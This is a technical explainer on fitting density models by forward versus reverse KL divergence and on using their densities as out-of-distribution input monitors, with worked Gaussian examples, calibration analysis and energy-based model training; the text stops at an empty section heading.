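# Forward and Reverse KL Fitting and the Use of Density Models to Detect Out-of-Distribution Inputs

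## Density models, KL divergence and input monitors

A density model is a statistical model that learns from examples how common different inputs are. It gives each new input a number, the density, which is high where there are many similar examples and low where there are few. Engineers can use the density to monitor a neural network, which tends to be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data. The monitor is a component that scores each input while the network runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its purpose is to distinguish in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from another source.

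Developers can fit a density model by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in either of two directions. The forward direction tends to make a limited model cover all the data, while the reverse direction tends to make it concentrate on part of the data. This suggests that the direction might determine which mistakes a monitor makes. A model that spreads too widely would let unfamiliar inputs pass, and one that concentrates too narrowly would raise alarms over familiar ones. Testing this idea requires care about what a density is and what one assumes about the unfamiliar inputs.

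### Bishop's proposal

Christopher Bishop set out the low-density rule in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). It was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of error. He proposed estimating the density p(x) of the training inputs and treating any input whose density falls below a chosen threshold as novel. He demonstrated this on a system that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) connected the idea to safety-critical systems, arguing that judging how far to trust a prediction requires understanding the role of the input distribution.

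*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the first such proposal, but others published similar ideas around the same time. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, paired a density model of the inputs with a classifier so that a fault monitor could account for types of fault missing from its training data. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

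A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), gives the example of a density model of car and truck photographs, in which density is high around the cars and trucks and low at a picture of a deer. Bishop's estimator used radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on points in the input space. According to *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), such methods typically do not scale to the high-dimensional data used in deep learning. Neural density models have since replaced them.

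### Density, mass and volume

Density is easy to confuse with probability. A region's probability mass is the share of readings that land in it, and density is mass divided by volume, which on a line is length. Suppose that half of a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other half evenly between 1 and 11. Each interval has a mass of 0.5, but the density is 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the short interval and 0.5/10 = 0.05 in the long one. Readings from the two intervals are equally common, yet their densities differ by a factor of 100. (Density, unlike mass, can exceed 1.) A monitor that flags readings with a density below 0.1 would raise an alarm on half of all normal readings. If the sensor jammed and kept returning the value 0.05, every reading would have the highest density, 5, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

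*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) gives a similar example using coloured pixels, each a point in three-dimensional space. Nearly all the pixels are close to black and fill a cube ten units on a side. About one in a thousand is white, and these fill a cube one unit on a side. The black pixels are a thousand times as common but fill a thousand times the volume, so black and white pixels have the same density. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, also in a unit cube, so the density there is ten times lower. A density threshold can therefore flag the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, but it cannot flag the white ones without also flagging the black.

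In high dimensions, a region of very low density can hold almost all of the probability mass because its volume can be so large. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and doubling the width of a region along each of these dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^3,072.

Density also depends on the units and coordinates used to record an input. For example, waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute have density p(x) = exp(−x). A wait of 0.1 minutes has density 0.90 and a wait of one minute has density 0.37, so the short wait counts as more normal. If we record the logarithm of the wait instead, the change-of-variables rule divides each density by the slope of the transformation, 1/x, and the two densities become 0.09 and 0.37. The order reverses, although any range of waits has the same probability as before. Järve, Haavel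 and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the same reversal and conclude that density-based detection depends on the space in which one works.

### The uniform-outlier assumption

The case for treating low density as a sign of an OOD input rests on a theorem about a slightly different quantity, the likelihood ratio. Let p_id be the density of in-distribution inputs and p_ood the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, if a monitor flags an input x when p_ood(x)/p_id(x) is above a threshold, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate on in-distribution inputs misses fewer OOD inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) formulate OOD detection in exactly these terms in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

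The difficulty is that p_ood is unknown. As Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, recount, Bishop put a constant in its place, to express the idea that outliers might turn up anywhere. If OOD inputs spread evenly over a region of volume V that contains the data, then p_ood(x) = 1/V and

p_ood(x) / p_id(x) = 1 / (V · p_id(x)).

The ratio now depends on the input only through p_id(x), and it falls as p_id(x) rises. Flagging inputs with a high ratio is therefore the same as flagging inputs with a low density, so Bishop's threshold is optimal. If a fraction α of all inputs is OOD, an input is more likely OOD than not when p_id(x) < α / ((1 − α)V). Järve and colleagues add that density gives the best possible AUROC under this assumption. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution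 one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Much of the later argument about density monitors depends on the assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed, which is a strange assumption for most real inputs. An image drawn uniformly from the space of all images looks like static on an untuned television, and few people who install a monitor expect static to be their main problem. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that using a generative model's likelihood as the score has the same objective as training a classifier to separate the data from uniform noise. The assumption is widespread, though often unstated. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most detectors based on distance from the training data also estimate only p_id, and so rely on the same assumption.

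Zhang and Wischik use two Gaussians to show what can happen when the assumption fails. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. Even under a perfect model of the training data, the average log-density is about −1.42 for in-distribution inputs and −0.92 for OOD inputs, because the OOD inputs lie near the peak of the training density. Ranking by low density gives an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing, while ranking by the likelihood ratio reverses the order and gives 0.94. On some real datasets, deep image models also assign higher likelihoods to OOD inputs than to in-distribution ones.

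The theorem does not require the OOD distribution to be uniform, however. Järve and colleagues show that density is an optimal score whenever the likelihood ratio is a decreasing function of p_id(x). An OOD Gaussian with twice the standard deviation of the training data meets that condition. Density monitors work well for outliers that surround the data but fail on outliers concentrated inside it.

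Whether inputs are uniformly distributed depends on the coordinates used to represent them. Järve and colleagues conjecture that there is always a representation in which the OOD inputs are uniform. This is not surprising when the OOD distribution is known, because Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that turns almost any distribution into a uniform one. But the construction requires p_ood, and anyone who has p_ood can use the likelihood ratio directly. The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

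### The model families

Most of the densities in this field come from five kinds of model. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the first four in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists.

A normalizing flow passes the input through a chain of invertible transformations f until the data resemble a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables rule gives the exact density at x as the Gaussian density at f(x) times the factor by which f stretches volume around x. An autoregressive model also computes p(x) exactly, but one component at a time, as p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) and so on. Language models that predict the next token from the previous ones are autoregressive.

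A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each input as generated from a short hidden code. An encoder network estimates the code from the input, and a decoder network turns the code back into an input. The density p(x) is an integral over all possible codes, which is too hard to compute, so training maximizes a lower bound on log p(x) instead. A monitor can use that bound as its score.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to the data in many small steps, and in doing so learns the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. One can use these gradients to compute a lower bound on log p(x) or, by solving a differential equation, its exact value up to numerical error.

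An energy-based model (EBM) gives each input an energy E(x), low for common inputs, and defines p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The partition function Z makes the density integrate to one, but computing it is usually impractical, which makes EBMs hard to train. Not knowing Z matters little for a monitor that uses a single model. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs from lowest to highest energy also ranks them from highest to lowest density.

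### Forward and reverse KL

Let p be the distribution of the data and q the model. The two divergences are

forward: KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

reverse: KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

where E_p is an average over inputs from the data and E_q an average over inputs that the model itself generates. Both are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. They are not equal in general. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, that p gives each a probability of 0.5, and that q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then the forward KL is 0.51 and the reverse KL is 0.37. If q drops the second input altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, because the data contain something the model calls impossible. The reverse KL only rises to 0.69. This difference lies behind the terms mass-covering, for a restricted model under forward KL, and mode-seeking, for one under reverse KL.

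Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a density model, chooses the q that gives the training examples x₁, …, xₙ the highest average log-density. It amounts to minimising forward KL:

KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log q(x)]

E_p[log q(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (log q(x₁) + … + log q(xₙ)).

The first term on the top line does not involve q, so the only way to lower the divergence is to raise the second.

Fitting a density by forward KL requires only samples from the data, which every developer has. Reverse KL requires the value of log p at points that the model generates. Nobody knows p for real data, so anyone who wants to fit a monitor's density by reverse KL must first find a substitute for it. Reverse KL is suited to problems where one can compute p up to a constant, such as variational inference, which VAEs use to train their encoders.

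### Setting up and judging a monitor

After fitting a density model, an engineer must still choose the threshold for flagging inputs. *DSDE* (2024), a paper on selecting models for OOD detection, gives a formula that needs no OOD examples. The engineer scores a set of in-distribution inputs, picks a tolerable fraction α of them to flag, and sets the threshold at the smallest score that has at least a fraction α of the others at or below it. With α = 0.05 and density as the score, the monitor flags about one normal input in twenty. The same calculation gives a p-value for any new input, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that score lower.

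Setting the threshold from held-out inputs is safer than setting it from training inputs, because a flexible model can assign inflated densities to its own training examples. Duarte and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model puts all its mass on the training points and assigns zero density to everything else. A threshold set from the training scores would then flag every new input.

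This procedure fixes the false-alarm rate, the fraction of in-distribution inputs that the monitor flags. The miss rate, the fraction of OOD inputs that pass, remains unknown because it depends on inputs nobody has yet collected. Lowering the density threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The ROC curve plots recall, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. AUROC averages recall over all false-alarm rates, so a monitor can have a good AUROC but poor recall at the few false-alarm rates an operator would accept.

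Many papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. Paplhám and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so for them it is the false-alarm rate of a monitor that catches 95% of OOD inputs. *DSDE* counts in-distribution inputs as positives, so there it is the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that pass the monitor.

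These rates do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but an operator's workload does. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one input in a thousand is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 that are OOD and flags 4,995 that are not, so its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is below 2%. Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) reflects this problem. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test, so AUC-PR figures from tests with different shares are not comparable.

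### New content and changed quality

"Out-of-distribution" covers at least two situations that an operator would want to handle differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from self-driving vehicles. A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market is new content, because it lies outside the conditions for which the designers made their safety case. When a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, or its camera is blurred, the inputs change in quality or style. Specialists call this second situation covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, the correct label for a stop sign doesn't change at night, and the network may well still recognise the sign.

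A density score does not distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the benchmark task is the same binary classification whether the OOD inputs come from a new class, a corruption or another domain. Zhang and Wischik find "semantics" hard to define rigorously and prefer to speak only of distinguishing one distribution from another. This keeps the mathematics simple, but an average over a mixed test set can then hide the fact that a monitor detects every blurred image and misses all new objects.

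Bishop's original worry was wrong outputs, but an unfamiliar input does not always produce one. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they detected OOD images, and again by how well they identified the avoidable part of a classifier's error. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 when the OOD images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. The likelihood ratio depends only on the densities of the inputs, not on what the network does with them.

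## Theory: what each KL direction predicts about a monitor's errors

Forward KL averages log p(x)/q(x) over real data. The ratio is very large where data occur but the model's density q(x) is close to zero, so fitting discourages near-zero density in those regions. Regions without data add nothing to the average, even if the model gives them density. A model too simple to match p will therefore tend to spread density into regions where no data occur. A monitor based on this model should raise few false alarms but miss OOD inputs that fall in those regions.

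Reverse KL averages log q(x)/p(x) over samples from the model q. This ratio is very large where the model has density but the data distribution p has almost none, and regions where the model has no density add nothing to the average. A model too simple to match p therefore tends to cover only part of it. A monitor that uses this model should detect OOD inputs but raise false alarms on familiar inputs that the model doesn't cover.

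*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) draws this distinction for approximate inference. It calls forward KL inclusive and reverse KL exclusive, or "zero-forcing", because p(x) = 0 forces q(x) = 0. The paper also says that exclusive divergences avoid "false positives", meaning places where the model has mass and the data do not. For a monitor, a positive is an alarm, so what Minka calls a false positive is an input the monitor misses.

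Both directions belong to the family of α-divergences, which approach reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. Minka fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow Gaussian and a short, wide one, for many values of α. At large negative α the fit covered only the short, wide peak, which had more mass despite its lower density. At large positive α the fit stretched over both peaks, and it changed fastest around α = 0.5.

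The other usual reference is *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), a textbook by Christopher Bishop, who also proposed the low-density rule. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) cites it for a graphical account of the contrast and cites Minka for the general treatment.

### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. A machine with two normal operating states might produce readings like these. The model is a single Gaussian, so it cannot match the data. Consider the OOD inputs x = 0, which is in the gap between the peaks, and x = 7, which is four standard deviations above the upper peak.

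Minimising forward KL means minimising

E_p[−log q(x)] = ½ log(2πv) + E_p[(x − m)²] / (2v).

The forward KL is smallest when the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 9 from the squared distance between each peak and the mean. The forward fit is therefore N(0, 10), with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Its density is highest at x = 0, where it is 28 times the true density. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe the same defect in another setting, where matching the mean of a two-peaked distribution centres the approximation on implausible values.

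Reverse KL has no such simple formula here, but we can compare candidates numerically. For q = N(3, 1), the reverse KL is close to log 2, or 0.69, because p(x) is about half of q(x) where q has most of its mass. Gaussians centred on zero do worse. N(0, 10) has a reverse KL of 0.94, and the best of them, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, has 0.84. The reverse fit is therefore roughly N(3, 1) or its mirror image N(−3, 1), which is equally good. Forward KL gives the opposite ranking, with 0.46 for N(0, 10) and 8.3 for N(3, 1).

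In *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) mapped the reverse KL of a single Gaussian against two peaks at the same positions but a tenth as wide. They too found that it favours one peak or the other.

Suppose each monitor accepts the central 99% of its own model's mass, which would give 1% false alarms if the model were right. The forward monitor accepts everything from −8.1 to 8.1, so it misses both OOD inputs, x = 0 and x = 7, and flags fewer than one ordinary input in seven million. The reverse monitor, with the fit at the upper peak, accepts 0.4 to 5.6. It flags both OOD inputs, but it also flags about half of all ordinary inputs, because the machine's lower operating state falls outside that range. So far, these results match the textbook prediction.

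### What calibration changes

The reverse monitor would flag about half of held-out in-distribution inputs, so an engineer who tested it on them would lower the threshold. Setting the threshold from held-out scores, instead of trusting the model's own probabilities, is called calibration. Calibrating for a 1% false alarm rate gives quite different results.

| Density and threshold | Accepted inputs | False alarms | x = 0 | x = 7 |
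|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fit, own 99% region | −8.1 to 8.1 | almost none | missed | missed |
| Reverse fit, own 99% region | 0.4 to 5.6 | 50% | flagged | flagged |
| Forward fit, calibrated | −5.3 to 5.3 | 1% | missed | flagged |
| Reverse fit, calibrated | −5.1 to 11.1 | 1% | missed | missed |
| True density, calibrated | 0.4 to 5.6 and −5.6 to −0.4 | 1% | flagged | flagged |

After calibration, the reverse fit produces misses instead of false alarms. Inputs from the lower operating state lie about six units from the centre of the reverse fit, and some lie eight units away. To accept them, the monitor must also accept everything within eight units on the other side, including x = 7. The forward fit, which was expected to be the more permissive one, now flags x = 7.

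The p-value of an OOD input is the share of ordinary inputs that score lower, which is also the false-alarm rate an operator would have to accept to flag it. Under the true density, the p-values are 0.3% for x = 0 and 0.003% for x = 7. Under the reverse fit they are 50% and 49%, so no threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate catches either input. The forward fit matches the true density at x = 7, but its p-value at x = 0 is 100% because it assigns its highest density to that point, the lowest-density point between the true peaks.

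How much this matters depends on where the OOD inputs fall. If they are spread evenly from −12 to 12, the calibrated forward fit misses 44% of them and the reverse fit misses 67%. The true density misses 43%, so the forward fit is almost as good as possible for such inputs. But if the peaks have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in He and colleagues' version, the density between them is much lower. The forward fit then misses 27% of evenly spread outliers and the reverse fit misses 52%, while the true density misses only 4%.

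A calibrated monitor uses only the order in which a model ranks inputs, so a difference in spread may have no effect. Suppose that two Gaussian measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and that the model treats them as independent. Forward KL gives each measurement its correct variance of 1, while reverse KL gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If each monitor accepts its own model's 99% region, the forward one flags about 3% of ordinary inputs and the reverse one about 35%. But both models rank inputs by their distance from the origin, so once the engineer calibrates the monitors to the same false-alarm rate, they flag the same inputs. Both would also accept a value of 1.5 for one measurement and −1.5 for the other, even though the correlation makes that pair extremely unlikely.

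Forward fitting can cause false alarms too. Minka gives an example with two binary variables that always agree: both are 0 a quarter of the time, and both are 1 otherwise. If a model must treat them as independent, forward KL preserves their separate frequencies. It gives "both 1" a probability of 9/16, "both 0" a probability of 1/16 and each kind of disagreement 3/16. Disagreements never occur in the data, yet each kind is three times as likely under the model as "both 0", which does occur. A monitor that uses this model to flag low-probability inputs cannot flag disagreements without also flagging a quarter of all normal inputs. Reverse KL puts all its mass on "both 1", so a monitor using that fit must also either accept disagreements or flag "both 0".

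### Restricted models and imperfect training

Both divergences are zero only when q equals p, so if the model family contains p and training finds the best member, both directions give the same density and the same monitor. In the two-peak example, fitting a mixture of two Gaussians would let either direction recover the data distribution exactly. The contrast between mass-covering and mode-seeking comes from models that are too restricted or from training that stops short of the optimum.

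Even with a restricted model, the two KL directions may not produce different monitors. If the two peaks lie at −1 and 1 instead of −3 and 3, they overlap so much that reverse KL also centres its Gaussian on zero, and the calibrated monitors are identical. He and colleagues use a related effect by adding Gaussian noise to both the target and the model before comparing them. With enough noise the peaks merge, and reverse KL is lower for a Gaussian that covers both. Their method combines several noise levels so that a model explores neighbouring peaks without losing the detail of each one.

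Neural density models are far more flexible than a single Gaussian, which weakens the textbook argument, but they can still fit badly. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, point out that the optimisation is non-convex for expressive models. Even when the model family contains the true distribution, training can settle on a local optimum that has high density where the data have none, which is the characteristic error of the forward direction. They observed this with a 100-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

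### Over-generalisation under maximum likelihood

Machine-learning researchers call this surplus coverage over-generalisation. Laine and Tomlin say that forward KL does not directly penalise high density far from the data. It does penalise it indirectly, because the model's density must integrate to one, so putting mass there leaves less for the training examples and lowers their likelihood.

The indirect penalty is weak. Suppose a model matches the data distribution p(x), except that it puts a share ε of its mass where data never occur. Its density on the data is then (1 − ε)p(x), and its forward KL is −log(1 − ε). Misplacing 1% of the mass adds only about 0.01 to the divergence, whether that mass lies just beside the data or far away. Reverse KL would be infinite in both cases. Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, make the general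 point that maximum likelihood measures how much mass leaves the training data but not where it goes.

Lucas and colleagues note that the indirect penalty would be enough with unlimited data and model capacity, because any misplaced mass would lower the likelihood and training could remove it. With a finite training set, the model has to place some mass away from the training examples, or it would give too little probability to new examples of the same kind. The architecture controls where this mass goes, and regularisation controls how much there is. Two models with the same likelihood on held-out data could therefore give very different scores to OOD inputs.

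Over-generalisation does more obvious harm to a model that generates data than to one that scores it. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments. The model gives every token some probability at every step. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of that probability, a passage of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them. Developers usually remove this tail when they generate text. But 3% divided among tens of thousands of tokens leaves each with a tiny probability, so a monitor would still assign a low probability to a passage full of them. A monitor relies on the density at the OOD input, which can exceed the density at the data if the misplaced mass falls in a small enough volume, even when the fit is nearly perfect as measured by forward KL.

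### Why reverse KL is hard to fit to data

A developer who wants a stricter density model cannot minimise reverse KL directly from a training set, because reverse KL requires the values of log p(x) and the training set contains only examples from p. Laine and Tomlin write that, to the best of their knowledge, forward KL is the only divergence that one can optimise directly from data.

Replacing p with the training set does not solve the problem. Li and Malik (2018) explain in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the training sample has zero probability everywhere except at its own examples, so any model that puts mass elsewhere has an infinite reverse KL. A model with a finite reverse KL must give zero density to every input outside the training set, so it cannot generalise, and a monitor based on it would flag every new input. Li and Malik add that the usual argument for reverse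 KL, that it avoids implausible samples, assumes unlimited data from the true distribution.

Their objection applies to the unsmoothed training sample. A developer could first smooth the sample, for example by placing a small Gaussian around each training example, and then fit the model to the result by reverse KL. But the model would inherit any errors in the smoothed density. A developer who trusted that density enough to fit a model to it could use it directly as the monitor's score, so the fitted model would need some other advantage, such as faster evaluation.

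Adversarial training offers an indirect route. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to distinguish real examples from generated ones. If D(x) is the probability that the best possible discriminator gives to "real", then

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so log[(1 − D(x)) / D(x)] = log[q(x)/p(x)].

We can estimate the reverse KL without knowing p by averaging the last expression over generated examples. Lucas and colleagues combined such a term with maximum likelihood, using a generator that also provides a likelihood score. An ordinary GAN generator provides no density for a monitor to use. The estimate depends on how close the discriminator is to optimal. Li and Malik cite work in which discriminators of limited size failed to detect that a generator had dropped whole groups of examples.

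### Where reverse KL is used

Reverse KL is practical where p is known up to a constant. In Bayesian statistics, for example, the distribution of a model's parameters given the data is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, both of which one can usually compute. Variational inference approximates that distribution with a simpler one. According to the University of Edinburgh's notes, most variational methods in machine learning minimise reverse KL, partly because it is easier to optimise. In this problem, p describes uncertainty about parameters, not the density of the inputs that reach a monitor.

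Physicists meet a similar problem when they know the energy E(x) of each arrangement of a set of particles but have no sample of typical arrangements. Writing p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z gives

KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(x) + E(x)] + log Z.

Since log Z does not depend on q, a developer can train a neural network to generate arrangements without knowing log Z. The main complaint about these samplers is that training with reverse KL can miss the smaller peaks, as the two-peak example would suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe this in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*. They approximate a forward objective instead, by giving more weight to generated samples that the known energy makes more probable. The builder of a monitor cannot do this, because they have samples of the data but no known energy. An energy-based model can supply an energy,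 but only after someone has fitted it to the data.

Reverse KL also appears in the reinforcement learning that developers use to adjust language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a common form of this training, which maximises

E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q||a).

Here a is the original model, r(y) is the reward for an output y, and β controls how close the adjusted model q must stay to the original. Dymetman shows that this is equivalent to minimising KL(q||p_β), where p_β(y) is proportional to a(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The target p_β is the original model's distribution, reweighted towards outputs with high reward.

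Dymetman computed an exact example with the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, where a checker rewards the nine whose first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the ideal distribution, which is the original model restricted to valid sequences. When fitted to that distribution by forward KL, the model put only about 39% of its mass on valid sequences. When trained on the reward objective (the reverse fit) with a very small β, it put 99.6% on one valid sequence and almost none on the other eight. If the two fits were used to detect invalid sequences, the forward fit would tend to miss them and the reverse fit would tend to flag valid sequences, at least before calibration.

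The collapse could occur even without the restriction. Dymetman repeated the training with a model that could represent the ideal distribution, and gradient descent still concentrated probability on a few sequences when β was small. As with Laine and Tomlin's mixtures, a sufficiently flexible model family did not ensure that training found the right distribution.

The target p_β describes outputs that earn a reward, not the text that users send. Aboulalaâ notes that this kind of training also makes a language model overconfident about the next token. Both are reasons to prefer the original model, which was trained by maximum likelihood on a large body of text, when flagging unusual text by its log-probability. That training text may still differ from the inputs the monitor should treat as normal.

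## How energy-based models are fitted and what their energies mean

An energy-based model needs no invertible layers, so almost any network that outputs a single number can supply the energy E(x). The model's density is q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the partition function. A monitor can often work without Z, but training must account for it, and the usual ways of doing so can leave parts of the energy function undetermined.

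### When a monitor can ignore the partition function

A monitor with one model and one threshold needs only the energy. Flagging inputs with a density below t is the same as flagging inputs with an energy above −log t − log Z. The engineer doesn't have to know either term, because calibration on held-out inputs sets the energy threshold directly. As Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, point out, a trained energy can also compare any two inputs, because Z cancels:

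q(x₁)/q(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁)).

An input whose energy is 3 units lower therefore has about 20 times the density.

Z matters when the energy depends on a context c, such as the time of day. The model then defines a separate density for each context, q(x|c) = exp(−E(x, c))/Z(c). Adding 10 to every energy in one context leaves the density there unchanged, because Z(c) falls by the same factor as the numerator. Suppose ordinary inputs have energies between 0 and 5 by day and between 10 and 15 at night. A single threshold of 8 would flag every ordinary night-time input. To avoid this, an engineer needs either an estimate of Z(c) or a threshold for each context. Separate thresholds are practical for day and night, but not for a context that rarely repeats, such as the previous frame of a video.

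Two training runs can arrive at the same density with energies that differ by a constant, so a threshold from the first run might flag everything or nothing in the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar drift when a network was trained on both familiar and OOD images. If the loss controlled only the gap between the two groups' energies, the gap could be stable while the energies themselves drifted. Training was more stable when each group had its own fixed target energy. Without such targets, the engineer has to recalibrate the threshold after every retraining.

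### The maximum-likelihood gradient

Fitting an energy-based model by forward KL means minimising

−E_p[log q(x)] = E_p[E(x)] + log Z.

The first term is an average over training examples. For the second, let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Then

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇exp(−E(x)) dx = −∫ q(x) ∇E(x) dx = −E_q[∇E(x)],

and the gradient of the whole loss is

E_p[∇E(x)] − E_q[∇E(x)].

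Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model. The two effects balance when the model's distribution matches the data.

A model with only three possible inputs, A, B and C, is fitted to data that are half A and half B. All energies start at zero, so the model gives each input a probability of one third. The gradient for each input's energy is its probability in the data minus its probability under the model, which is 0.17 for A and B and −0.33 for C. A step of size 1 lowers the energies of A and B to −0.17 and raises that of C to 0.33, and the probability of C falls from 0.33 to 0.23. Further steps make that probability negligible. C never occurs in the data, so its energy rises only because the model gives it probability.

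Now suppose the sampling procedure returns A and B equally often but never C. The estimated gradient is zero for all three inputs, so training stops immediately. C is still as likely as A under the model, and a monitor would treat C as normal.

### Contrastive divergence and short Langevin chains

Exact sampling from a neural energy model of images is impractical. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, uses approximate samples instead. With Langevin dynamics, a common choice of sampler, each update of the network has four steps:

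1. Choose a set of starting points x₀.
2. Move each point slightly downhill in energy and add noise: x_{k+1} = x_k − (ε²/2)∇ₓE(x_k) + εz_k, where ε sets the step size and z_k is standard Gaussian noise.
3. Repeat the move K times.
4. Raise the energy of the end points and lower the energy of a batch of training examples.

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual starting points for the MCMC chains used in training. Hinton's contrastive divergence starts the chains from training examples, persistent contrastive divergence continues them from where they ended in earlier updates, and other versions start them from noise.

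With enough sufficiently small steps, the chains' end points would follow the model's distribution. This can take thousands of steps, according to *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (Kim and Ye, 2022), but common practice is to use 100 or fewer. A short chain usually moves into the nearest low-energy region and stays there. It contributes nothing to the gradient in regions away from its path, so the energies in those regions depend on how the network extrapolates.

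In high dimensions those regions make up nearly all of the space. Kim and Ye show that random starting points lie in a thin shell. For example, if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image is uniform between −1 and 1, nearly every starting point is between 31 and 33 units from the centre, while the corners of the space are 55 units away. Training can shape the energy along a path from the shell to the data and leave it arbitrary everywhere else.

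Kim and Ye also trained a model on two narrow Gaussian peaks of equal weight, using 40-step chains. The end points matched the data, so training had almost stopped, but the energies were wrong. The model made one peak much lower than the other and gave a large part of the empty space a higher density than it gave half of the data. The number of chains that reach a peak depends on how many start on the slopes around it, not on how much mass the model gives it. Restarting chains from stored end points did not help, because each chain stayed at the peak where it restarted.

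A second shortcut is to make the downhill move larger relative to the noise. If the ratio is ρ times the correct one, a chain that converges samples from a density proportional to exp(−ρE(x)), which is sharper than the model. Matching these samples to the data gives a model proportional to p(x)^(1/ρ). With ρ = 10, the value in Kim and Ye's experiment, a peak's standard deviation grows from 0.05 to about 0.16. This widening alone would not affect a calibrated monitor, because p(x)^(1/ρ) ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does. But if the peak heights are also wrong, the model can rank a wide band of empty space around the taller peak above some real data.

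Nijkamp and colleagues found a similar fault in image models. Short chains produced realistic pictures, but much longer chains produced oversaturated ones with energies far below those of real photographs. A monitor using such a model would rate an oversaturated image as more normal than a training image. The researchers concluded that these energies do not represent even an approximate density of the data. They obtained realistic long-run samples on flower photographs with 500 steps, persistent starting points and carefully tuned noise. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) proposes keeping the short-chain sampler and discarding the density, which suits image generation but leaves a monitor without a score for its inputs.

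### Training with a learned sampler

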